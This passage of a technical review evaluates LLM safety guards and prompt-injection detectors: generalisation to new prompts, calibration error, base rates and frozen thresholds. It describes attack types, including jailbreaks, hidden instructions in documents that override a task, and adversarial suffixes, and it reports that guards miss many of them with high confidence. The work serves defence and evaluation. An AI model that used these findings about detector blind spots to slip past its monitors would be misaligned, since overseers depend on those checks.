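| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |

According to the paper's summary, the probe caught more indirect injections than either guard at matched false-alarm rates. In the table, the probe did catch more than Llama Guard 3, but Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many as the probe. Prompt Guard 2 did worse than the probe only on direct harmful requests, which Meta didn't design it to detect. The probe could also read injections in tool outputs, a fifth attack type whose format neither guard could process.

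The guards may have been trained on some of these public prompts, which would give them an advantage over the probe, since it was never trained on the dataset used to test it. Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on password extraction may also be misleading, because every prompt in that category included the same system prompt about guarding a secret. A detector that responded to that text would catch them all, whatever the user wrote.

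### Ten guards on prompts they had not seen

Fomin's probes show a flaw in a testing method, but they aren't products. Young tested ten released guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones, many of which phrased a request in the language of business or research. Qwen3Guard 8B scored highest on the public prompts, but its score dropped the most on the new ones.

These falls are hard to compare, because 38% of the public prompts were harmless but only 7% of the new ones were. A guard that labelled everything safe would score 38% on the first set and 7% on the second, a fall of 31 points, even though its ability to detect harm hadn't changed. Young's class counts make it possible to work out how much harmful content each guard caught. The last column gives a range because the paper doesn't report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard got right.

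| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Fall in points | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | about 22% | 19–27% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | about 59% | 47–55% |
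| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | about 50% | 46–53% |

The top three guards did perform worse on unseen prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B, however, caught about as much harmful content in both sets, so its 26-point fall comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts. Young recommends judging guards by how well they generalise and names Granite Guardian 3.2 5B as the best on that measure. But its small gap between the two sets is no advantage, because it was already poor on familiar prompts. It caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set, and across all the tests it got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong.

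The new prompts may also make the guards look worse than they are. Young chose attack styles that seemed likely to work, and some of the labels are debatable. The prompts labeled harmful include a plea for a refund after the return period, which breaks no rule in a typical guard's policy. Young also counts a "safe" verdict as a miss in another category, where one example asks which household chemicals people should never mix, a question a pharmacy would want its guard to allow.

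Young attributes the falls in score to two possible causes, overfitting, in which a guard learns the style of public benchmarks, and contamination, in which the test prompts end up in the training data. Young's results can't distinguish between them, and some of the new prompts may just be harder.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports contamination in its guard's training data, which contained 21.3% of the test prompts from Aegis-2.0, a common benchmark, and 3.2% of those from ToxicChat. But scores can be inflated without contamination, as they were when Fomin kept training and test prompts separate.

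The effect of overlap between training and test data can be small. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a test on 412 prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark that shared little wording and no attack strategy with the training data. F1 scores were only two to three points lower than on the full benchmark. However, the prompts still came from WildJailbreak, so a guard that had learned patterns typical of such datasets could still have benefited from them.

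Two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Some answers contained the harmful material that the guard should have blocked. Young suggests that both models reverted to their original training as chat assistants.

Young calls this an attack vector, but most systems process a guard's output without showing it to the user. The more likely danger is that software that checks for the word "unsafe" doesn't find it and lets the prompt through. An operator can prevent that by blocking any input for which the guard returns no valid label.

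### Ordinary shift, drift and attackers who adapt

Distribution shift needs no attacker, since a company may simply add a new kind of document. An adaptive attacker, in contrast, searches for inputs that the guard misses. These tests measure different things:

| Test | What is new to the guard | Does the attacker react to the guard? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | individual prompts from familiar datasets | no |
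| Leave-one-dataset-out | a dataset's topics, format and style | no |
| Young's new prompts | attack styles that the author expected to work | no, the prompts were fixed in advance |
| Tests on later months | whatever users and attackers have started writing | usually not |
| Red-teaming | anything the attackers can find | yes |

Fomin warns that a probe with a small leave-one-dataset-out gap could still be easy to attack, and cites Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences.

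Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how a detector's miss rate changes over months. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, then trained a detector on the first month alone. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Retraining solved most of the problem, even without new human labels. Each week the detector labelled the latest prompts, and the team retrained it on those labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, the same as with perfect human labels. A detector that was never retrained caught 95.8%. The method works because popular jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's detector recognised nearly all of the next week's. But when self-training started with one week of labelled data instead of a month,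 it did slightly worse than no retraining at a 1% false-alarm rate (97.5% caught, against 98.0%).

The timeline is partly simulated. The team created about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining harmful requests with 76 templates from one website, sampling the templates according to their votes at the time. The rise in misses therefore depends heavily on which templates were popular there in 2023, and misses could rise faster or slower for a guard in use today.

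Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't try to evade it. The self-trained detector caught only 14% and 10% of the successful jailbreaks from two automatically generated kinds that were absent from the data. Those jailbreaks targeted the main model, so an attacker who also optimised against the detector would probably do better.

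## What a guard's confidence score means and how far off it is

Guards miss many attacks that differ from their training data. Those misses would do less damage if the guards' confidence scores were well calibrated, because an operator could then treat a low-confidence "safe" verdict differently from a high-confidence one. On public benchmarks, the scores are mostly poorly calibrated.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

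A guard's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, the confidence is the larger of the score and one minus the score, so it always lies between 50% and 100%.

A guard is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence p, a share p of its verdicts is right:

P(verdict is right | confidence = p) = p

No one can test this for every exact value of p, since a finite test may contain only one verdict with a confidence of 0.9137. Researchers instead sort verdicts into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

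ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m, N is the total number of verdicts, acc_m is the share of the bin's verdicts that are right, and conf_m is the bin's average confidence.

Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts at 95% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.125

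The result, 0.125 or 12.5%, is an average over two groups of verdicts. The less confident verdicts are exactly as reliable as their scores imply, but the more confident ones, which an operator would be most inclined to trust, are wrong six times as often as their scores imply.

A reliability diagram shows where the gaps are by plotting each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated guard's bins all lie on the diagonal. The guard is overconfident in bins below the diagonal, where it is right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident in bins above it. In the example, the 60% bin is on the diagonal and the 95% bin is 25 points below it. The diagram doesn't show how many verdicts are in each bin, so Liu and colleagues print the distribution of confidence above each one.

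Small samples inflate ECE because it counts any chance gap between confidence and accuracy as error, whether accuracy is above or below confidence. If a perfectly calibrated guard gives ten verdicts at 90% confidence, the measured gap will average about 7 percentage points. With 1,000 verdicts, it will average less than one point.

### The same score when harm is rare

Guard scores that are calibrated for one mix of inputs can be badly miscalibrated for another. Benchmarks usually contain a much larger share of harmful material than ordinary traffic does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that developers often pick test prompts because they are likely to cause failures, so the tests are a poor guide to how often failures happen in use.

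Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, and a guard gives a score of 0.8 to 80 of the harmful prompts and 20 of the harmless ones. Of the 100 prompts with that score, 80 are harmful, so the score is exactly right.

Now suppose the guard screens 100,000 real prompts, of which one in 100 is harmful. If it treats each kind of prompt as it did on the benchmark, it scores 8% of the 1,000 harmful prompts (80) and 2% of the 99,000 harmless ones (1,980) at 0.8. Only 80 of these 2,060 prompts, or 3.9%, are harmful, so a score of 0.8 now overstates the probability of harm about twentyfold.

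The general correction, which *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) traces to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues, follows from Bayes' rule. It is simplest in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If s is the old score, s′ the corrected one, and π and π′ are the old and new shares of harmful inputs:

s′ / (1 − s′) = s / (1 − s) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

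In the example, the old odds are 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Multiplying by 1/99 gives odds of 0.040, or a probability of 3.9%. By the same formula, a score of 0.99 on the balanced benchmark means a 50% probability of harm in the real traffic, and a score of 0.2 means about 0.25%. The correction lowers every score but keeps them in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

Some guards' scores depend on an assumption about how common harmful text is. Lek and colleagues convert LLaDA-Guard's output into a probability by assuming that harmful and harmless text are equally common. An operator who knew the real proportion of harmful text could adjust the probability accordingly.

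The correction is exact only if the proportion of harmful prompts is all that changes, which is unlikely. Ordinary harmless prompts are often easier to classify than the harmless prompts in a benchmark, many of which researchers wrote to look suspicious. Abbasi and colleagues measured this effect on a detector of hijacked AI agents with an AUROC of 0.879. They set the threshold to catch 80% of hijacked sessions and assumed that 2% of sessions were hijacked. Only 7.6% of the detector's alerts were correct. The figure was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all difficult. An operator therefore needs a sample of real traffic as well as an estimate of how much of it is harmful.

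The share of unsafe items in a test set can change which of two methods looks better calibrated. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) compared scores from one selected prompt with the average over several prompts, for 14 combinations of model and dataset. With about 40% of the items unsafe, averaging had clearly lower expected calibration error (ECE) in 12 combinations. After the items were reweighted so that 5% were unsafe, averaging had lower ECE in ten combinations and the single prompt had lower ECE in four.

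### Nine guards on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues posted the first systematic audit of guards' calibration in October 2024 and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They tested nine guards on seven datasets of prompts, four of responses, and one of jailbreaks. The table gives each guard's average ECE on the eleven prompt and response datasets, with the lowest and highest results in brackets. Aegis-Guard is NVIDIA's version of Llama Guard, and the HarmBench classifiers judge whether an attack on a model succeeded.

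| Guard | ECE on prompts | ECE on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% (9.0–68.1) | 22.7% (14.2–29.1) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% (12.2–34.7) | 23.2% (12.8–29.9) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% (7.6–33.4) | 24.0% (11.1–32.3) |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7% (8.0–50.5) | 26.1% (18.1–30.9) |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0% (8.2–59.4) | 19.4% (15.2–25.6) |
| WildGuard | 14.4% (4.4–33.8) | 18.8% (12.8–23.3) |
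| HarmBench-Llama | not tested | 28.0% (15.1–52.5) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | not tested | 17.8% (13.1–25.6) |
| MD-Judge | not tested | 11.4% (7.7–17.7) |

WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts and MD-Judge the lowest on responses, but both averages were above 10%, which Liu and colleagues consider poor. The variation between datasets is at least as worrying. WildGuard's confidence was close to its accuracy on one set of prompts and about 34 points off on another, so an operator can't assume that a guard with a good average will be well calibrated on a new product's traffic.

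Some of this variation comes from the datasets' different shares of harmful content. Only 13% of the ToxicChat prompts were harmful, compared with 44% of WildGuard's test prompts and all of the prompts in two other sets. As the correction above shows, the same score should imply a different probability of harm when the share of harmful prompts differs. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), which discusses the same problem in medical tests, notes that the correction may matter little when a classifier separates the classes well, but these guards often failed to do so.

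Most of the guards were overconfident. On WildGuard's test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave more than half of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. The reliability diagrams show overconfidence in Llama Guard 2 and both HarmBench classifiers too. The two Aegis guards and MD-Judge gave less extreme confidence scores, which may help explain MD-Judge's low ECE.

Liu and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the harmful prompts among the 1,725 in the WildGuard test set and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the harmless ones, or about 263 misses and 43 false alarms. The rows below show what this overconfidence means for each verdict. The first uses those counts, and the second applies the same error rates to traffic in which 1% of prompts are harmful.

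| Share of prompts that are harmful | "Safe" verdicts that are wrong | "Unsafe" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (benchmark) | 22% | 8% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 87% |

On the benchmark, an operator should be wary of a "safe" verdict with 95% confidence. In the second case, "safe" verdicts are right more than 99% of the time on average, but most "unsafe" verdicts are wrong. A benchmark can therefore show that a guard's scores are unreliable without showing which verdicts an operator should distrust in practice. Despite the 0.4% figure, the guard would still miss more than a third of the harmful prompts.

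### High F1 and high ECE on jailbreaks

The jailbreak dataset contained 602 prompts and various models' responses to them. ECE ranged from 34.9% for WildGuard to 69.3% for the original Llama Guard on the prompts, and from 12.1% to 30.8% on the responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change the wording of prompts more than that of responses. Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the high errors, since the three Llama Guards they checked did no worse on the longest prompts than on the shortest.

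WildGuard's result looks contradictory at first, because its F1 score on the same prompts was 92.8%. In terms of counts, the formula for F1 is:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + misses + false alarms)

F1 counts only verdicts. A harmful prompt that scores 0.51 improves it exactly as much as one that scores 0.99, but ECE treats the two very differently. Suppose a guard judges 100 jailbreaks, catches 87 with a score of 0.75 each and misses 13 with a score of 0.05 each:

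F1 = 174 / (174 + 13) = 0.93

ECE = 0.87 × |1 − 0.75| + 0.13 × |0 − 0.95| = 0.34

These figures are close to WildGuard's. Nearly two thirds of the ECE in this example comes from verdicts that were all correct, though the guard was only 75% confident in them.

Something similar must have happened with WildGuard if Liu and colleagues calculated its F1 and ECE from the same verdicts. An F1 of 92.8% allows at most 15.5 errors for every 100 attacks caught, so at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, even if the guard was certain of every mistake. At least 21.5 points of WildGuard's 34.9-point ECE must therefore come from underconfidence, in bins where it was right more often than its confidence implied.

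That is odd for a guard that was mostly overconfident on ordinary prompts. Liu and colleagues don't provide a reliability diagram for the jailbreaks, so it isn't clear whether WildGuard became underconfident or whether the two measures came from slightly different calculations. Either way, the 34.9% is weak evidence that WildGuard was overconfident about jailbreaks, but better evidence that a high F1 score doesn't make a guard's scores usable as probabilities.

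### Differences between response models

Liu and colleagues also split the jailbreak responses according to which of ten models had written them. ECE varied widely for every guard:

| Guard | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE | Average of the ten | All responses together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 5.8% (Qwen) | 39.4% (Zephyr) | 24.8% | 24.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17.1% (Qwen) | 36.5% (Koala) | 27.8% | 20.8% |
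| MD-Judge | 14.4% (Qwen) | 26.2% (Koala) | 21.2% | 12.9% |
| WildGuard | 9.2% (Qwen) | 37.3% (Koala) | 19.8% | 13.1% |

The researchers blame training data that comes from too few models. Meta, for example, trained Llama Guard on responses from its own models. Their evidence is mixed, because WildGuard still varied by 28 points even though its training data came from a wider range of models.

Chance probably accounts for some of the spread. Each of the ten groups had only 33 to 69 responses, divided among 15 bins, so many of the bins must have held just a few. In the last two columns of the table, WildGuard's ECE averages 19.8% across the groups but is 13.1% on the full set, which contains all of those responses and a few others. Chance could produce this gap, but so could real differences between the groups, because overconfidence on one model's responses can cancel underconfidence on another's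 when they share a bin.

In a smaller test with proprietary models, all nine guards had an ECE of 0.0% on responses from GPT-4. The attacks had mostly failed, so the responses were plain refusals that any guard could recognise. On responses from GPT-3.5, ECE ranged from 0.0% to 39.1%. A guard can therefore seem well calibrated because the main model is good at refusing, but may do much worse when an attack succeeds.

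### Guards and general models on the same items

Hu tested calibration again in *Safety-Flag*, released in September 2026, using 198 to 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, about 1,400 in total, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Six general-purpose models and four guards judged the same items, so differences between them can't come from different test data. All four guards date from 2024. Lek and colleagues tested newer guards too, including Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, and found average ECEs between 9% and 26% across 13 guards.

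For the general models, Hu calculated confidence from the logits of the two answer letters, much as Liu and colleagues did with verdict words. Hu also asked each model to rate its own confidence from 1 to 10. These ratings were better calibrated than the logit-based scores for all six models. For Llama-3.1-8B, they lowered the ECE from 0.368 to 0.189. But the ratings are coarse and were worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

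The comparison between guards and general models leaves out one benchmark, on everyday moral judgments, because guards aren't meant to make them. The figures below are averages over the other six.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models (mean) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
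| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |

Aegis and WildGuard were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names. Without those results, the guards' average ECE was 0.13, still well below the general models' 0.205. But much of the difference comes from one very poorly calibrated general model, Llama-3.1-8B. Without it, the general models' average is about 0.17, calculated from Hu's results for the individual benchmarks. The largest general model, Qwen2.5-32B, was better calibrated than Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma.

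The two guards with the fewest false alarms also missed the most harmful content. ShieldGemma missed half of it, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm and the benchmarks include many others. An operator concerned only with those four types would see fewer misses, but ShieldGemma's low false-alarm rate would be little help to anyone who needs broader coverage.

Disagreements about labels also affect ECE. If 10% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a guard that was always right and always 99% confident would appear to be 90% accurate and have an ECE of 0.09. To check the labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 independently relabel 150 items from six of the benchmarks. Their agreement with the existing labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89 and 0.87 overall, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis. Some of the apparent overconfidence on Aegis may therefore come from disagreement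 about what counts as harmful.

### A low ECE with many misses

A model can have a good ECE and still be a poor moderator. OLMo-2-7B had the second-lowest ECE of Hu's general models when Hu pooled all seven benchmarks, almost level with Qwen2.5-32B:

| Model | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Pooled ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 |
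| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 |

OLMo-2-7B missed twice as many harmful items as Qwen2.5-7B but was less confident. If both models were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is about 80% for OLMo-2-7B and 99% for Qwen2.5-7B. ECE measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is often wrong can still have a low ECE if its confidence is only moderate.

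Pooling the benchmarks also makes OLMo-2-7B look better calibrated. When Hu averaged the seven benchmarks' separate ECEs instead, OLMo-2-7B's figure rose to 0.172, while Qwen2.5-32B's barely changed, at 0.131. OLMo-2-7B's ECE was 0.039 on Aegis but 0.446 on BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of harmful items, so an operator whose traffic resembled BeaverTails would learn almost nothing from the pooled figure.

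The problem is visible when the items are split by their true label. OLMo-2-7B's ECE was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged nearly everything, had the opposite pattern, with 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. These split figures help show which mistakes a model makes, but they don't test calibration itself. In the benchmark example above, a score of 0.8 was perfectly calibrated across 80 harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones, but the harmful prompts alone would show a gap of 0.2 and the harmless ones a gap of 0.8.

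A guard could have a perfect ECE and still be useless. If 1% of inputs are harmful and a guard gives every input a harm score of 0.01, it labels everything safe with 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time. Its ECE is therefore zero, but it misses every harmful input and its AUROC is 0.5.

A score can also become poorly calibrated while its ranking stays intact. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that a change in the inputs could do this to a harmfulness score and also shift its best threshold. This failure is easier to repair, since rescaling the scores can improve calibration without changing their order.

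A model can also have a high F1 score even if its confidence scores don't reliably rank harmful requests above safe ones. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores on harmful requests of 88.8% for its guard and 88.5% for a DeepSeek model. With each model's threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, the guard caught 78.6% of harmful ones and the DeepSeek model caught 46.6%. The guard would therefore be far more useful to an operator with a strict limit on false alarms.

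ECE also ignores what each mistake costs. Hu compares moderators with a formula in which π is the share of harmful content and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Suppose 5% of content is harmful. If a miss counts the same as a false alarm, the weighted error is 0.120 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.181 for Qwen2.5-32B, so OLMo-2-7B is the better choice even though it misses more than half of the harmful content. If a miss counts ten times as much, the weighted errors are 0.364 and 0.220, and Qwen2.5-32B is better. The two models are equal when a miss counts about 3.7 times as much as a false alarm, or about 19 times if only 1% of content is harmful. Their ECEs differ by 0.001, so ECE doesn't help in choosing between them.

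## Confident misses when a fixed threshold meets new attacks

Operators often choose a threshold by testing a guard on harmless inputs and allowing a small share of false alarms. If they keep that threshold while the inputs change, the guard may miss more attacks or block more harmless text than they planned. Biswas measured both effects in ProtectAI-v2 and the two Prompt Guard 2 models, along with how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack.

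### Setting a threshold and leaving it alone

Biswas set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 harmless prompts from a public dataset of direct prompt injections, so about 1% of these prompts, or four, caused a false alarm. The thresholds were very low, at 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for Prompt Guard 2 (86M) and 0.021 for Prompt Guard 2 (22M).

If the score is read as a probability, a threshold of 0.004 blocks inputs that have a 99.6% chance of being harmless. Such a low threshold can still work, because most harmless prompts score close to zero and an attack that scores 0.01 can stand out from them.

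Biswas then froze the thresholds and applied them to four sets of attacks. Two were the 263 direct injections from the same dataset as the harmless prompts and a set of 396 jailbreaks. The other two came from BIPIA and consisted of emails and tables, each with one hidden instruction at the end. In 60 of these documents, the instruction inserted a scam or misinformation. In the other 150, it overrode the model's task without adding anything harmful, for example by making it answer in another language. At the pharmacy, a customer review ending with such an instruction could make the assistant reply in a language the customer can't read.

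### How confident the misses were

Severity is the average confidence that a detector places in "safe" on the attacks it misses. If M is the set of missed attacks and pᵢ is the score of attack i:

S = (1 / |M|) × Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over M

A detector that misses three attacks with scores of 0.002, 0.010 and 0.018 has a severity of 0.99. Harmless inputs don't enter the formula, so severity doesn't depend on how common attacks are. Each cell below gives the miss rate followed by the severity.

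| Attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 0.55 / 0.999 | 0.53 / 0.999 | 0.84 / 0.996 |
| Harmful instructions in documents | 0.65 / 0.995 | 0.22 / 0.998 | 0.90 / 0.996 |
| Task-overriding instructions in documents | 0.69 / 0.993 | 0.69 / 0.998 | 0.97 / 0.996 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.14 / 0.995 | 0.01 / too few misses | 0.08 / 0.990 |

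Miss rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.97, while severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed far more attacks than the larger one, but its misses were about equally confident. All three detectors missed most of the task-overriding instructions. The 95% interval was 62% to 77% for both ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2, so chance is unlikely to explain that result.

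The change of input can't be the whole problem, because the detectors already missed more than half of the direct injections, which came from the dataset used to set the thresholds. Prompt Guard 2 (86M) even did better on harmful instructions in documents than on direct injections. Biswas also trained a classifier that separated the direct injections almost perfectly from each of the other sets of attacks (AUROC 0.99 to 1.00), including the jailbreaks, which the detectors handled well. So how different the new attacks looked didn't predict how many the detectors would miss.

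### Why the usual calibration error can look healthy

Biswas calculated expected calibration error (ECE) in two ways. The pooled version sorts attacks and harmless inputs together into bins by attack score, then compares each bin's average score with its share of attacks. The ECE that Liu and colleagues reported instead compares confidence in the predicted label with accuracy, so inputs with scores of 0.02 and 0.98 both count as 98% confident and share a bin. The figures here therefore aren't comparable with those for Llama Guard or WildGuard.

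The other version uses only the attacks. If N₊ is the number of attacks and n_b the number in bin b:

attack-only ECE = Σ (n_b / N₊) × |1 − average score in bin b|

Every input is an attack, so the correct label is always 1 and no bin's average score can exceed 1. The formula then reduces to one minus the average score across all attacks.

For Prompt Guard 2 (86M) on harmful instructions in documents, the same scores gave a pooled ECE of 0.062 and an attack-only ECE of 0.907. Averaged over the three detectors and both kinds of document attack, the pooled ECE was 0.146 and the attack-only ECE was 0.915.

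Biswas proves that this gap can be as wide as possible when attacks are rare. In any bin, the calibration gap times the number of inputs in the bin equals the difference between the number of attacks and the sum of the scores. A missed attack with score p can add at most 1 − p, and so at most 1, to that difference. Pooled ECE divides the total across bins by the total number of inputs N, so m missed attacks can add at most m / N.

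Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.001 to 50 attacks among 10,000 inputs and misses them all:

most they can add to pooled ECE = 50 × 0.999 / 10,000 = 0.004995

severity = 1 − 0.001 = 0.999

The 50 misses add at most 0.005 to pooled ECE. If the pool had 100,000 inputs, they would add at most 0.0005, but their severity would still be 0.999.

The measured figures show the same dilution. The test of harmful instructions had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a detector that scored every document at zero would miss every attack and still have a pooled ECE of 60 / 838, or 0.072. Prompt Guard 2 (86M) did hardly better, at 0.062. On the task-overriding instructions, that detector would get 0.162, and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 got 0.159. Their pooled ECE mostly reflected the share of attacks in the test.

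Like Hu's split figures, though, attack-only ECE doesn't test calibration itself, because even perfectly calibrated scores can show a large gap on attacks alone.

A guard model can also have a high attack-only ECE and a low miss rate. Prompt Guard 2 (86M) gave the harmful instructions an average score of 0.093 but caught 78% of them because its threshold was 0.004. The miss rate is the relevant measure for an operator who uses only the verdicts. Attack-only ECE matters more to someone who reads the scores as probabilities, because they would take an average of 0.093 to mean that most of these attacks were probably harmless.

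### When no threshold works

When a frozen threshold fails, moving it helps if it was in the wrong place, but if the detector can't rank attacks above harmless inputs, moving it only trades misses for false alarms. To distinguish the two cases, Biswas set new thresholds that gave 1% false alarms on the harmless documents themselves. The results below are for task-overriding instructions. The last row shows results for the Qwen2.5-7B judge, which Biswas asked whether each input contained an injection.

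| Detector | AUROC | Missed, frozen threshold | Harmless documents flagged, frozen threshold | Missed, re-tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.424 | 69.3% | 39.7% | 99.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.625 | 69.3% | 14.5% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.585 | 96.7% | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.909 | 80.5% | 0.1% | not reported |

At the frozen threshold, ProtectAI-v2 did worse than chance, flagging 31% of the documents that contained an instruction and 40% of those that didn't. Some harmless documents scored so high that holding false alarms to 1% required a threshold of 1.000, which let nearly every attack through. Re-tuning the thresholds made all three encoders miss more attacks, because the frozen thresholds had been catching attacks while also raising far more false alarms than the 1% target allowed.

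The judge had the opposite problem. Its scores separated attacks from harmless documents well, but it still missed 80.5% of the attacks, with a severity of 1.000. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, a tenth of the intended rate, so its threshold was too strict for this kind of input. Biswas calls this a pure calibration failure because only the threshold was wrong.

That probably overrates the judge. A lower threshold would catch more attacks, but Biswas doesn't report how many, and an AUROC of 0.909 doesn't guarantee that the judge would catch most attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose 90 of 1,000 harmless documents score higher than every attack and the rest score lower. The AUROC is 0.91, but a threshold that allows ten false alarms (1%) catches no attacks. If the scores of attacks and harmless documents instead form two bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC corresponds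 to catching about a third of the attacks at that rate.

This happens with real detectors. Prompt Guard 2 (86M) had an AUROC of 0.894 on harmful instructions in documents, close to the judge's, but it missed 68% of them after re-tuning.

### The same split in other detectors

Evidence from other detectors supports the distinction. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a main model's internal computations, using four main models and twelve jailbreak families. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applied them to prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the main model. On a separate collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and main model exceeded the 5% false-alarm target.

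Those false alarms had made the detectors look better at catching attacks. With Llama-2 as the main model and the threshold from Dolly, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks, averaged across attack families, but flagged 23.6% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the threshold using real prompts, false alarms fell to 5.4% and the average detection rate to 57.0%.

After that change, some attack families went almost undetected. MTK caught only 11.4% of the attacks in one family, which adds an adversarial suffix to each request, even though its AUROC on that family was 0.942. The attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly would have caught all of them while raising the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. Another detector, HiddenDetect, had an AUROC of 0.090 on the same family with Llama-3. It ranked most of the attacks below harmless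 prompts, so no reasonable threshold would have helped.

At a stricter target of 1% false alarms, no detector that used a model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although average AUROC was as high as 0.962. AUROC covers all false-alarm rates, most of which are too high for any operator to accept.

Akinrele and Gowda found a similar contrast for ProtectAI-v2. When the harmless prompts contained words typical of injections, it caught none of 339 injections at a 1% false-alarm rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate. On a standard injection benchmark, it caught 33% at a 5% false-alarm rate, slightly more than any model the researchers trained.

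They suspect that poor calibration explains why several detectors fail at strict false-alarm limits, but their method makes that unlikely. They calculated the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from each test set's ranking, which amounts to choosing a new threshold for each set. Rescaling the scores wouldn't change the ranking, so the detectors must have failed because the highest-scoring harmless prompts outranked most of the attacks.

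Even a well-chosen threshold may not suit the next version of a detector. Shire and Kim trained one detector five times with different random seeds, and the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. An operator who retrained the detector and kept the old threshold could get very different error rates. None of their detectors, at any threshold, reached an F1 score of 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of harmless prompts from outside sources. At best, this detector flagged about 23% of them at that F1 score.

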